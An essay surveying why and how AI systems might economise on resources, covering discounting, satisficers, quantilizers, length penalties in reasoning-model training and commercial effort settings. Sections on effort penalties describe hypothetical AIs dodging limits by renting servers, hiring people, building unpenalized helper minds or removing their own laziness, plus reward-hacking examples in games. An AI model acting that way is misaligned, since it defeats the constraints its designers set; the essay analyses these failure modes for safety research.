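Bostrom argues that an agent may have a use for more resources even when its goal is easily met. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could use them to check that it had made 32, and then to check again. Suppose there is an initial 10% chance of a mistake, and each check finds and corrects nine tenths of the mistakes that remain. The first check adds 0.09 to the chance of success, the second adds 0.009, and the tenth adds less than a billionth. An agent that loses nothing by checking never stops, but one that loses even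 a millionth of the value of success with each check stops after five.

The paperclip agent is an odd example of thrift, however, because it may go on acquiring resources but has little reason to save them. It could use them only for more checks. Some goals give an AI a direct reason not to acquire resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

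Abundance removes an AI's reason to save resources, but not necessarily its reason to acquire more. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, plenty elsewhere gives an agent no reason to leave a region untouched unless it values the state of that region. They present this against Frank Tipler's assertion that powerful agents will leave humanity alone because resources are so plentiful. Bostrom argues that once an agent can build a self-copying space probe, gathering more resources takes so little that even slightly useful ones are worth collecting. Yet a machine with idle processors loses almost nothing by running a wasteful search on them. It may still be short of time, because extra processors don't speed up steps that must happen in order. A very well-equipped AI might therefore waste hardware to save seconds.

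The argument also doesn't cover machines that don't plan, such as the postal sorter, which would never look for a faster reading procedure however many letters it lost. Omohundro replies that self-improvement turns any kind of system into a rational planner, because each irrationality wastes resources. He describes a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. Evolution corrects such mistakes only if they occur often enough, whereas a system that can redesign itself would look for them in advance. But he assumes the system already understands its own design and tries to improve it, which is much of what the argument was supposed to show.

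Bostrom is more cautious about how far the process would go. An agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it never expects to meet one, removing every inconsistency may not be worth the trouble. He gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that economises on intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

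If an AI plans and has several uses for its hardware but not enough hardware for all of them, having any goal seems to automatically give it a reason to save resources. The strength of that reason depends on how much the AI gives up by using each resource, which can be close to nothing.

### Patience and speed

An agent might use as little energy as possible and still be indifferent between reaching its goal today and reaching it in a million years. Whether it prefers today depends on its horizon, meaning how far ahead it looks, and on discounting, which gives less weight to later rewards. Hutter's formula for AIXI, for example, requires a specified lifetime, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls the choice of horizon the model's only significant arbitrariness.

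The usual method is geometric discounting. It multiplies a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

V = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed exponential discounting in 1937 and stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary. According to *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), economists adopted it because it is easy to work with, and it doesn't follow from rationality.

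Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines an agent's effective horizon as the number of steps that contain about half of the total weight. For geometric discounting this is ln 2 / ln(1/γ). A factor of 0.95 gives a horizon of 14 steps, and a factor of 0.99 gives 69. The formula counts steps, so the horizon in seconds depends on how fast the machine takes them. With a factor of 0.99:

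| Steps per second | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward one second away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 seconds | 0.99 |
| 10 | 6.9 seconds | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.69 seconds | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.069 seconds | 0.00004 |

At 1,000 steps a second, the agent would take a reward of 1 immediately rather than a reward of 20,000 one second later. An engineer who speeds up a machine without changing its discount factor unintentionally shortens its horizon by the same proportion. Keeping the horizon at 69 seconds would require raising the factor to about 0.99999.

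The faster agent looks odd under one justification for geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter note in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) that a discount factor of γ suits an agent that has a probability of 1 − γ of dying at each step. A factor of 0.99 at 1,000 steps a second therefore suits a machine with an expected lifetime of a tenth of a second. If the real danger is power cuts, a faster processor doesn't make them more frequent.

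Whether discounting gives an agent a reason to save time depends on what counts as a step. In Hutter's models, the environment stays paused while the agent thinks, so the agent could deliberate for a century within a single cycle without discounting future rewards. Faster hardware would make it more impatient in real time only if the cycles also got shorter.

Hutter also describes a discount with no fixed time scale. If the reward in cycle *k* has a weight of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), the effective horizon always equals the agent's age. Hutter remarks that people seem to plan ahead by at most about as many years as they have lived. Under this rule, a machine's speed doesn't change how far ahead it looks. After running for a day, it looks about a day ahead, whether that day contained a thousand cycles or a billion.

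### Plans that an agent will keep

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later, when the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, they take the $100. Hyperbolic discounting produces this reversal. In a simple version, the weight of a reward is 1/(1 + delay in days). At first, the $110 is worth 110/32, or 3.44, and the $100 is worth 100/31, or 3.23. After 30 days, the $110 is worth 55 and the $100 is worth 100. A geometric discounter with a factor of 0.99 per day prefers the $110 both times.

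Lattimore and Hutter work out exactly which ways of discounting avoid such reversals. They let an agent use a different set of weights at every age. Write *d*(*k*, *t*) for the weight that an agent of age *k* gives to a reward at time *t*. The agent will stick to its plans in every possible environment if and only if, for each age *k*, there is a number α(*k*) such that

*d*(*k*, *t*) = α(*k*) × *d*(1, *t*) for every *t* from *k* onwards

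As an agent gets older, the weights on its remaining rewards may change only by a common factor. If the weights depend only on the length of the delay, geometric discounting is the only kind that meets this condition. If they depend on the date, many other kinds also meet it, including Hutter's age-based horizon and a fixed lifetime in which every reward counts fully until a certain date and not at all afterwards.

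A horizon that moves with the agent breaks the condition, and the result can be terrible. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single reward at any time, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead plans to wait once and then collect 2/3. At the second step it can see the 3/4, so it waits again. It waits forever and gets nothing. A geometric discounter with a factor of 0.99 collects at the ninth or tenth step, which it values equally, and gets at least 0.9.

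An agent that knows it will change its mind can treat its later selves as other players in a game and choose the best plan that none of them will abandon. In the waiting example, the two such plans are to collect at the first odd-numbered step or at the first even-numbered one. The agent should therefore wait once and take the 2/3, which is worse than 0.9 but much better than nothing.

Small inconsistencies are mostly harmless. Lattimore and Hutter prove a limit on the loss that depends on how much the weights change from one age to the next, so rounding errors in a discount factor do little damage. They also point out that game-playing programs commonly look a fixed number of moves ahead and rarely have this problem, presumably because few games offer a prize that keeps growing while the player waits.

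### Waiting forever, and waiting for good reasons

An agent that doesn't discount future rewards can also postpone forever, which Hutter summarizes as "Immortal agents are lazy." In his example, the reward for acting in cycle *k* is (*k* − 1)/*k*, so it is always slightly better to act later. An agent with a lifetime of *m* cycles waits until the last one, and an agent with an endless future never acts.

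Real machines break down. If the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in each cycle, it should act after about 100 cycles, for a reward of 0.99. It doesn't need a discount to do this, because waiting longer already increases the risk that it breaks down before acting. Lattimore and Hutter mention a proposal to drop discounting for this reason and let any reason to hurry come from the environment.

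Such an agent could still be far more patient than any person. Bostrom argues that because galaxies last for billions of years, if the goal is to do as much good as possible over that time, reducing the risk that humanity's future in space permanently fails by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For an AI whose project will produce value for a billion years, raising the chance of success from 90% to 91% is worth a wait of about 11 million years. If the AI discounts future value by 1% a year, the same improvement is worth a wait of only 13 months.

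A patient agent might therefore test a plan for centuries before carrying it out, but it would still have reason to acquire resources early. Omohundro argues that doing so lets an agent use them for longer and keeps rivals from getting them first, and Bostrom notes that distant galaxies are drifting permanently out of reach. Discounting the future wouldn't make an impatient agent stop expanding either. Resources in the far future are worth almost nothing to it now, but Bostrom points out that the effort of collecting them also lies in the far future, so the discount shrinks both by the same factor.

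### Would economising resemble human effort?

People also economise on thought, and for them this involves a feeling of effort. In 2013 the psychologist Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that this feeling tracks an opportunity cost. Some mental systems, such as those used to hold a plan in mind, can serve many purposes but only a few at a time. While someone uses these systems for arithmetic, they are unavailable for anything else, and the feeling of effort reflects the value of their best alternative use. If so, arithmetic should feel harder with a phone on the desk. Holton and Holton deny that the feeling measures cost at all.

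In the same year, the neuroscientists Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen proposed a theory of how the brain decides how hard to try. Their example of control is a task in which people see the word "red" printed in green and have to name the colour of the ink, which means overriding the habit of reading. For each possible control signal *s*, the brain estimates an expected value of control:

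EVC(*s*) = Σ P(*o* | *s*) × V(*o*) − Cost(*s*)

Here *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, and the cost rises with the intensity of the signal. The brain uses the signal with the highest value. Suppose that low, medium and high control have success rates of 50%, 75% and 88% and costs of 0, 1 and 3. If success is worth 10, the values are 5, 6.5 and 5.8, so medium control is best. If success is worth 30, the values are 15, 21.5 and 23.4, and high control becomes best.

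The formula has the same form as the value of a computation, and a machine could use it unchanged. But the theory leaves open why exerting control has a downside. If the reason is that different tasks interfere with each other in shared circuits, a machine could avoid most of the interference by giving each task its own copy. If the reason is that supervising a task takes computation, every copy would still need that computation.

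A person has only one brain, so doing the accounts means not doing something more interesting. A machine that can copy itself onto spare hardware can give the interesting task to a second copy. Under Kurzban's theory, the first copy has no reason to slow down when something better comes up.

The opportunity cost moves from the individual copy to the hardware that all the copies share. If a company has 100 processors and 80 tasks that need one each, running another copy only uses electricity and adds wear. If it has 300 tasks, each processor in use keeps a waiting task from starting, and the opportunity cost of using it is the value of the best waiting task. That cost is the same for every copy, whether its task is tedious or fascinating, whereas an hour of human work can feel hard or easy depending on what the person is doing.

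### Can a calculated price replace a feeling?

People investigate new things because they enjoy it. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a machine without that enjoyment could still discover things it wasn't already looking for. It could notice that odd facts sometimes turn out to be valuable for reasons nobody foresaw, estimate how often that happens, and set aside time accordingly. It might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but look into a discoloured patch of ground only when that took little time or effort. The argument is about curiosity but applies to other feelings as well.

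They expect a superintelligence to work roughly this way, and think that even an AI that began with a drive like curiosity might replace it with a calculation. The AI would have no reason to add the pleasure afterwards. They compare adding it to a person taking a pill to feel delighted whenever they open a car door, which wouldn't make them any better at buying groceries.

They say the same of boredom, which is closer to effort because both can move a person away from a task that no longer seems worth continuing. A machine can decide when to stop by comparing the expected gain from continuing with that from trying something else. In their example, an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake spends a million years sampling every kind, then eats the best one over and over until the end of time without minding the repetition. By the same reasoning, a machine could stop a calculation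 because its processors had a better use, without finding the calculation unpleasant.

The argument is convincing about the pleasure and the displeasure, but less convincing in its claim that calculation would be the most efficient method for every mind. As with other decisions about how to think, working out what else the time could be used for, and how valuable that would be, can take longer than the thought itself, so a machine under time pressure would need a shortcut.

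Griffiths provides the best support for the opposing view, that limited general-purpose minds would converge on something like effort. He describes a person, from an engineer's standpoint, as a self-contained system that carries its own power supply and performs a wide range of tasks in real time. Most machines don't have to do all of that at once. He makes an exception for a space probe that has to make its own decisions with little power and a slow connection to Earth, and suggests that such a machine might come to resemble people in some respects.

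A probe like that can't start a second copy of itself when a second task turns up, and it can't ask for help in time. It would benefit from one quick, rough signal that applied to every task, rose when something more valuable was waiting, and pushed it towards stopping. This signal would serve much of the function that Kurzban attributes to the feeling of effort. It might also rise as the battery ran down, which would look much like tiredness, though a recharge would end it.

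The two views are closer than they first appear. Yudkowsky and Soares treat "value of information" as a function that many mechanisms could perform, and they expect real AIs to perform it through something other than pure calculation or human curiosity. A rough signal of the time and computation that thinking uses would fit that description. The case for convergence gives good reason to expect AIs to perform this function, but little reason to expect them to share human details, such as people's particular dislike of long division.

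Training could also leave an AI with a preference for saving resources that no longer serves any purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants its code to use memory elegantly because that instinct once helped it reach some other goal and training made it permanent. Such an AI would keep saving memory even after its owners had given it more than it could ever use, whereas an AI that saved memory only when it calculated that memory was scarce would stop.

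## What happens when a cost of effort is written into an AI's objective?

A designer could also make an AI economical on purpose, in the hope that it would be safer. Lazy people seldom try to take over the world, and *Laziness in AI*, a forum post, suggests imitating them by giving an AI "harsh utility penalties for doing hard work". In the simplest version, the designer subtracts a price *c* for each unit of resources:

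U = value of the result − *c* × resources used

An AI whose objective includes a cost of effort has a reason to stop when further work would add less value than it costs. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes the behaviour designers want. An AI asked for one pink car paints one car and stops, instead of trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score.

Suppose an AI's objective gives a pink car a value of 1 and subtracts a fixed cost for each hour of machine work. Painting the car takes ten hours and leaves the AI 99.9% sure of success. With another million hours, it could inspect the paint repeatedly, install cameras and post guards, and so become 99.99% sure. The extra certainty is worth 0.0009, so the AI will take these precautions if an hour costs less than about a billionth. If an hour costs more than about 0.1, the AI won't paint the car at all. If the cost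 is between these two values, it will paint the car without taking the extra precautions.

That range depends on which plans the designer thought of. An AI might find a way to get the same extra certainty in one hour, perhaps by threatening the neighbours instead of guarding the car, and any penalty below 0.0009 would then be too low. The penalty also depends only on how much work a plan takes, not on how much harm it does, so it can favour a quick but harmful plan.

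In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would be less dangerous if it didn't try very hard, since it wouldn't put much thought into outmanoeuvring its programmers. But they doubt that designers could easily build an AI that is very intelligent yet not ambitious enough to remake the world.

### Work that the price leaves out

A designer can penalize an AI only for effort that somebody measures. An AI penalized for using its own processor time can avoid the penalty by renting a server or hiring people. A language model penalized for each token can write a 30-token command that starts a program running for a week. As Omohundro points out, everything a machine does uses free energy, so a penalty on all the free energy that the AI causes anyone to use would in principle leave nothing out. But working out which energy use the AI had caused would be much harder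 than measuring energy use.

Looking for a loophole also takes thought, so an AI whose objective penalizes thinking might stop before it found a complicated one. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* considers agents whose utility depends heavily on the parts of the world that carry out their thinking. It suggests that such agents might behave in ways that have no equivalent in an agent outside its world, such as AIXI, though it presents its specific arguments as rough and exploratory. At best, the penalty protects against loopholes that are hard to find, not easy ones such as renting a server.

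Another loophole is to build a second mind. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a very lazy person who finds an easy way to create a harder-working mind and hands it all the work. In the car example, suppose each hour of the AI's work subtracts 0.01 from its score. If it spends ten hours painting the car itself, it gets 0.999 − 0.10 = 0.899. If it spends one hour building a helper whose work isn't penalized, it gets 0.999 − 0.01 = 0.989. The helper's own objective may not penalize work either, which would give it a reason to go on to the million hours of inspections.

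Yudkowsky and Soares add that a lazy AI might "cure" itself of its laziness. This is plausible for an AI that stops when the job is done, but less so for one whose utility subtracts all its future work, because the cured version would work far too much by the AI's current standard.

A designer could also penalize the AI for its helpers' effort, but would then have to define a helper. A copy of the AI clearly counts, but a contractor or a company that the AI has persuaded to take an interest in pink cars might not. The AI's own parts can cause the same problem. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* warns that an AI with a limited goal might still contain a subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible".

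### Any plan above a threshold

Instead of penalizing effort, a designer could build an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. This uses satisficing, Simon's rule for when to stop searching, as a safety measure. The forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the example of an agent that assigns a utility of 1 to each paperclip and has a threshold of 9. Once the agent is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected utility reaches the threshold, so it has no reason to count them again.

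The threshold excludes poor plans but not extreme ones. A plan certain to produce 20 paperclips passes, and so does one with a 90% chance of covering the planet in them. Even a 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips passes, because its expected value is 10. A commenter suggested capping the utility at 9, so that further paperclips add nothing. The agent would then reject the 1 in 10^100 gamble, but it would still maximize its certainty of having nine paperclips, and so would go back to counting them.

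The post also argues that such an agent may turn itself into a maximiser, since a maximiser would get at least as much expected utility and rewriting itself may be easier than finding a good plan. A commenter gives the example of Sally, a game show contestant with a threshold of 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9 and, if she refuses, 10. Sally would accept the 9, so she would average only 8.5. A maximiser would wait for the 10 and average 9, so Sally can reach her threshold only by becoming a maximiser.

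Other commenters replied that she could choose her whole strategy in advance and refuse the 9 without rewriting herself, though she would then act like a maximiser anyway. An agent that already expects to reach its threshold has no reason to change itself. The post's title is therefore too strong, but the threshold doesn't give the agent a reason to avoid becoming a maximiser either. The agent's safety depends on which acceptable plan it finds first.

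### A random choice from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a rule that makes extreme plans unlikely. It starts with a probability for each action, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It then ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. When *q* is 1, it imitates a person. As *q* approaches 0, it comes to choose the best action a person might take.

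Write *D*(*a*) for the ordinary probability of action *a* and *Q*(*a*) for the quantilizer's. The actions in the best fraction have ordinary probabilities that add up to *q*. To make them add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each by *q*, and it gives every other action a probability of 0. An action on the boundary may get less than its full share, but no action gets more than

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*

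Now let *h*(*a*) be the harm that an action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*) *h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) *h*(*a*)

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of ordinary behaviour, or ten times if *q* is 0.1. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is.

Suppose a person is equally likely to take any of 1,000 actions, one of which does 1,000 units of harm and has the highest score. The person does 1 unit of harm on average, and a maximiser does 1,000. A quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 chooses at random among the best 100 actions, so its expected harm is 10 units. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, its average score is about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for the person. Lowering *q* to 0.01 raises the average score only to about 0.995 but raises the expected harm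 to 100 units.

The quantilizer also addresses the helper problem. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, says that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under its ordinary probabilities. If a person would build such a helper one time in a billion, a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 would do so at most one time in 100 million.

Developers already use a related idea when they train language models on human ratings. A comment on *Explained Simply* points out that this training penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour. However, the penalty depends on an average distance, which Ortega and colleagues also use to measure deliberation, and this can stay small even when a disastrous action becomes much more likely. A model could raise the probability of such an action from one in a million to one in a hundred and move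 only 0.12 bits. A quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 moves 3.3 bits but could raise that probability to at most one in 100,000.

How useful the bound is depends on the ordinary probabilities. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyzes a quantilizer that gives every option the same ordinary probability. If most options involve first gaining a lot of resources, most of the best tenth probably will too.

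MIRI also acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated decisions. Over six decisions with a *q* of 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 10^6 times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. To keep the overall factor at ten, the agent would have to either choose among complete plans or use a *q* of about 0.68 for each decision, which would make it only slightly better than a person. The bound also offers little protection if ordinary actions often do great harm but bring great benefits that offset it, since the quantilizer might multiply the harm without multiplying the benefits.

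*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that receives false rewards in some situations. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and are false in 1% of situations. The best threshold in the paper's analysis is then 0.9, so the agent chooses at random among situations that appear to give a reward of at least 0.9. The paper assumes these make up at least a tenth of all situations, so at most one in ten of them can have a false reward. The agent therefore gets a true reward of at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on average, while a maximiser might choose a situation with a false reward and get nothing.

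In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately poor scoring rules. In one, the rule rewarded a walking figure for leaning forward, so an agent that maximised the score leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, which scored points but wasn't what the designer wanted.

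The quantilizers, which imitated the highest-scoring human attempts, did better than the maximiser by the designer's true standard in all three games. But one clearly beat plain imitation only in the walking game, and in the other two they did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory guaranteed a result only in pinball, because the guarantee requires a limit on how much the score can understate an action's true value, and the other two games had no such limit.

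A quantilizer also has to generate and score many ordinary actions to choose one. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. It also argues that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous to the extent that it becomes more powerful than the model supplying its ordinary actions. This is consistent with Taylor's bound, which limits how fast the danger can grow but doesn't prevent it from growing.

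### A price on every token

Developers do put a price on effort when they train reasoning models, but to save money and time. The usual form is the length penalty, a deduction from the reward for every token. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse a simple version, in which *L* is the number of tokens and γ is the price of each one:

reward = 1 − γ × *L* for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one

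Suppose a model can answer in 500 tokens and be right 70% of the time, or in 4,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time. The average rewards are 0.7 × (1 − 500γ) and 0.9 × (1 − 4,000γ).

| Price per token (γ) | Average reward, 500 tokens | Average reward, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.00003 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 0.00006 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.0001 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 0.0002 | 0.63 | 0.18 |

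The two are equal when γ is about 0.00006. Above that value, training favours the short answer, even though it is wrong three times as often. Above 0.00025, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens gets a lower reward than a wrong one.

This version never penalizes a wrong answer, so a long attempt at a hard problem is worth making however likely it is to fail, as long as a correct answer would still earn some reward. Suppose a model can spend 4,000 tokens on a problem for a 10% chance of solving it, or give up after 20 tokens, and γ is 0.00005. Trying earns 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 on average, while giving up earns nothing.

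If the developers apply the penalty to failed attempts too, trying earns 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 on average, while giving up earns −0.001. Training then favours giving up on any problem the model would solve less than about 20% of the time. That would be sensible if a token really were worth that much. But a model that stops trying hard problems also stops producing the occasional successes it could learn from.

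In practice, a model trained with a cost of effort may not learn to give up. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several small models with a reward that penalized length in every attempt, right or wrong. One model's answers at first became shorter without becoming less accurate, then grew longer again, mainly because the wrong answers did. He and colleagues suspect that the pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, so more of its answers became incoherent. When they rewarded length instead, the answers grew longer, but later in training the model increasingly repeated itself.

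*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also penalizes wrong answers, and its formula penalizes each token more heavily on questions rated more difficult. At the highest rating, a correct answer of 4,500 tokens receives a reward of −0.3, which is lower than the reward of about −0.23 for a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Wan and colleagues nevertheless report large reductions in token use without a loss of performance, perhaps because few answers in training came near that extreme.

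### Why a flat price lowers accuracy

Peng and colleagues trace the damage to two features of the training. First, in a common method, the model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that earn more than the group's average. Second, wrong answers earn 0, with no deduction for length, which distorts the comparison. If two of eight attempts are correct and those two average 2,000 tokens, the method in effect compares each correct answer's length with 500 tokens, not 2,000. With a γ of 0.0001, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens scores 0.65 relative to the group, but it would score 0.80 if its length were compared with the average for correct answers. Training therefore reinforces correct answers less strongly, especially on hard questions, where most attempts fail.

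The penalty γ is also the same for every question, so a value low enough to allow a long proof does little to shorten a long-winded answer to a simple sum.

Their method compares lengths only among correct answers and multiplies the penalty by the share of attempts that were correct. If two attempts in eight succeed, the penalty has a quarter of its full strength. They trained a small DeepSeek model in several ways and evaluated it on tests that included a set of school-level problems and the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

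| Training | School problems: correct | Tokens | AIME 2025: correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| Reward for correctness only | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Flat price per token | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| Peng and colleagues' method | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

The flat penalty lowered scores most on the easy problems, where the model cut its answers to a quarter of their original length and scored nine percentage points lower than with training for correctness alone. On the AIME, the loss was 1.7 points, or about half a problem on a 30-problem exam. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a flat penalty is too weak on easy questions.

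Adjusting the penalty to each problem's difficulty did matter on the AIME. Without that adjustment, the new method scored 21.9%, no better than the model before training. The gains were also smaller on a second model. After training, it used 26% fewer tokens on the AIME, but its score fell from 31.1% to 29.8%.

Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Balancing the Reasoning Load*, go further by rewarding longer answers on hard problems, up to a limit, while penalizing length on easy ones. They noticed that models gave shorter answers to problems the models never solved than to those they sometimes solved, and call this overconfidence. Compared with training for correctness alone, their method made answers 12% shorter and raised accuracy by 1.85%.

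He et al. doubt that a model should always use more tokens on harder questions. They found that length mattered mainly on questions the model got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time, and that longer answers barely helped on the hardest ones. Their method sorts the attempts at each question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. It then rewards shorter or longer answers, depending on which half was more accurate, and ignores length if the halves were equally accurate.

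Across four sets of mathematics problems, this method raised one model's accuracy from 52.7% to 57.4% and cut its answers from about 11,100 tokens to 6,900. Training for correctness alone raised accuracy to 54.8% and cut the answers to about 7,800 tokens. Training capped every answer at 6,144 tokens, which may have worked like a deadline even without a penalty for length. DAST, an older difficulty-based method, lowered the same model's accuracy to 44.1%, so adjusting for difficulty doesn't guarantee an improvement.

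### A goal, an estimate or a habit

A model trained with a length penalty may come to value brevity for its own sake, weigh an estimated penalty for each token against accuracy, or just write less out of habit. It could also save tokens as a means to some other goal. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* discusses an AI that largely wants to help but also has a "drive to score well", and describes this as somewhat similar to the current situation. Such an AI would be brief only while it expected brevity to improve its score.

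Adjusting the penalty for difficulty makes the model less likely to learn the simplest habit, treating all questions alike, because it then needs some way to tell easy questions from hard ones. But the training procedure measures difficulty by comparing several attempts at the same question, and a user normally asks for only one. The model must therefore rely on something it can detect in the question or in its own progress. That could be an estimate of how much further reasoning would help, or a learned association between competition-style wording and long answers.

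Changing the token penalty after training would help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a developer tells the model that token use carries no penalty on a certain task and only accuracy matters. A model that weighs token use against accuracy should write more wherever that would help. A model with a fixed habit, or one that valued brevity for its own sake, would carry on as before. The developer could then offer a new way to save tokens, such as passing the reasoning to another program. Valuing brevity would give a model a reason to use it, but a habit would not.

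The papers' accuracy and length figures can't show which of these a model has learned. A habit of brevity would do little for safety, because a model could keep its answers short and still start a program that did an enormous amount of work.

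## Do today's reasoning models fit their effort to the problem?

A model's developer can't know how much each user will care about each answer, so the large companies now offer an effort setting, which lets users choose how much work a model puts into a request. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Effort*, a documentation page for programmers, lists five levels for Claude models: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Most of the models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium.

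The effort setting affects every token the model produces, including tool calls, which are requests to run a search or another program. At low effort, Claude makes fewer tool calls and combines several operations into one. The setting therefore affects some work that a penalty on reasoning tokens alone would miss. It has less effect on the length of the final reply, and Anthropic advises users of Claude Opus 5 who want shorter replies to ask for them.

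### A signal in the prompt

Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Programmers can also set a strict token limit, which stops the model even if it hasn't finished. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the system writes the chosen effort level into the prompt, so the model receives it along with the question. Ordinary sentences can have a similar effect. Adding "Please think hard before responding." encourages reasoning, and asking for a direct answer discourages it, though not reliably on Claude Haiku 5.5.

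Because the effort level is only guidance, the amount of reasoning still varies between questions. At low effort, Claude may answer a simple question without reasoning, but it still reasons about a sufficiently hard one, though less than it would at a higher level. Anthropic says the model evaluates each request and determines whether reasoning would improve the answer. That is close to the value of computation, with the user deciding how much weight to give the time and computation used. But this is the company's own description of its product, and a learned habit of writing more about questions that look complicated would fit that description equally well.

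Effort levels such as "high" also don't stand for a fixed price per token, and a user who knew exactly what an answer was worth couldn't enter that number. Anthropic warns that the same level produces different amounts of reasoning on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and its predecessor. It recommends trying several levels on sample problems and comparing the results, which amounts to measuring a performance profile by hand.

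OpenAI offers a similar control. Its downloadable GPT-OSS models have three effort levels, and GPT-5 also has a lower one called minimal. Laurent's *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all charge the same rate for reasoning tokens as for visible output.

### What more effort buys

The effort setting can greatly change how much a model costs to run. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* measured this on choices that took a model between 1 and 12 steps. When one option was preselected (a nudge, meaning a change in how a choice is presented), moving GPT-5 from minimal to low effort multiplied the cost by nearly 30, and moving it to medium multiplied the cost by more than 100. These ratios are large partly because the model reasoned very little at minimal effort. At low effort it used roughly 200 to 500 reasoning tokens per step, so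 a 12-step choice could use up to about 6,000.

The extra reasoning made the strongest models less sensitive to nudges, though not immune to them. But its cost also depended on how the choice was presented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much when an option was preselected as when none was. The researchers suggest that the model may have needed more reasoning to evaluate the nudge itself.

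The gains shrink at higher effort levels. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 gets most of the benefit at high, and that max often adds only a little over xhigh. It also warns that max can lead Claude Opus 4.7 to overthink on some tasks. An anytime algorithm that keeps the best answer it has found so far can't do worse with more time, but a reasoning model can reach the right answer and then abandon it.

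### Too much on easy problems

Overthinking means reasoning for so long that the extra tokens add nothing or make the answer worse. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) survey the research on it in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*. Several studies found that accuracy rises as the reasoning gets longer, then falls. On trivial problems, reasoning models can write tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary language models for almost no gain in accuracy.

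Much of the wasted effort comes from models failing to stop. They often don't recognise that they have reached a correct answer, so they keep checking it or return to approaches they had already rejected. Some keep reasoning when told to answer directly, and some discard a correct answer that researchers have given them. When a question lacks necessary information, models tend to identify the gap early and then speculate at length about what the user meant.

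Hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so accuracy would fall at great lengths even if length itself made no difference. He et al. reduced this problem by comparing answers to the same question. They measured how far each answer's length was from the average length of the correct answers to that question. On questions that a model sometimes got right, it was most accurate near that average or slightly below it, and less accurate when its answers were much shorter or much longer.

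Even this comparison leaves some doubt, because an attempt may have gone wrong before it grew long. He and colleagues therefore also compared a small model before and after training it to be brief. Its answers became shorter at every level of difficulty, and it did better on a notable share of the questions it had previously got right between a quarter and half of the time. They conclude that the extra steps had often replaced a correct line of reasoning with a wrong one. But the training also rewarded correct answers, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

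### Too little on hard ones

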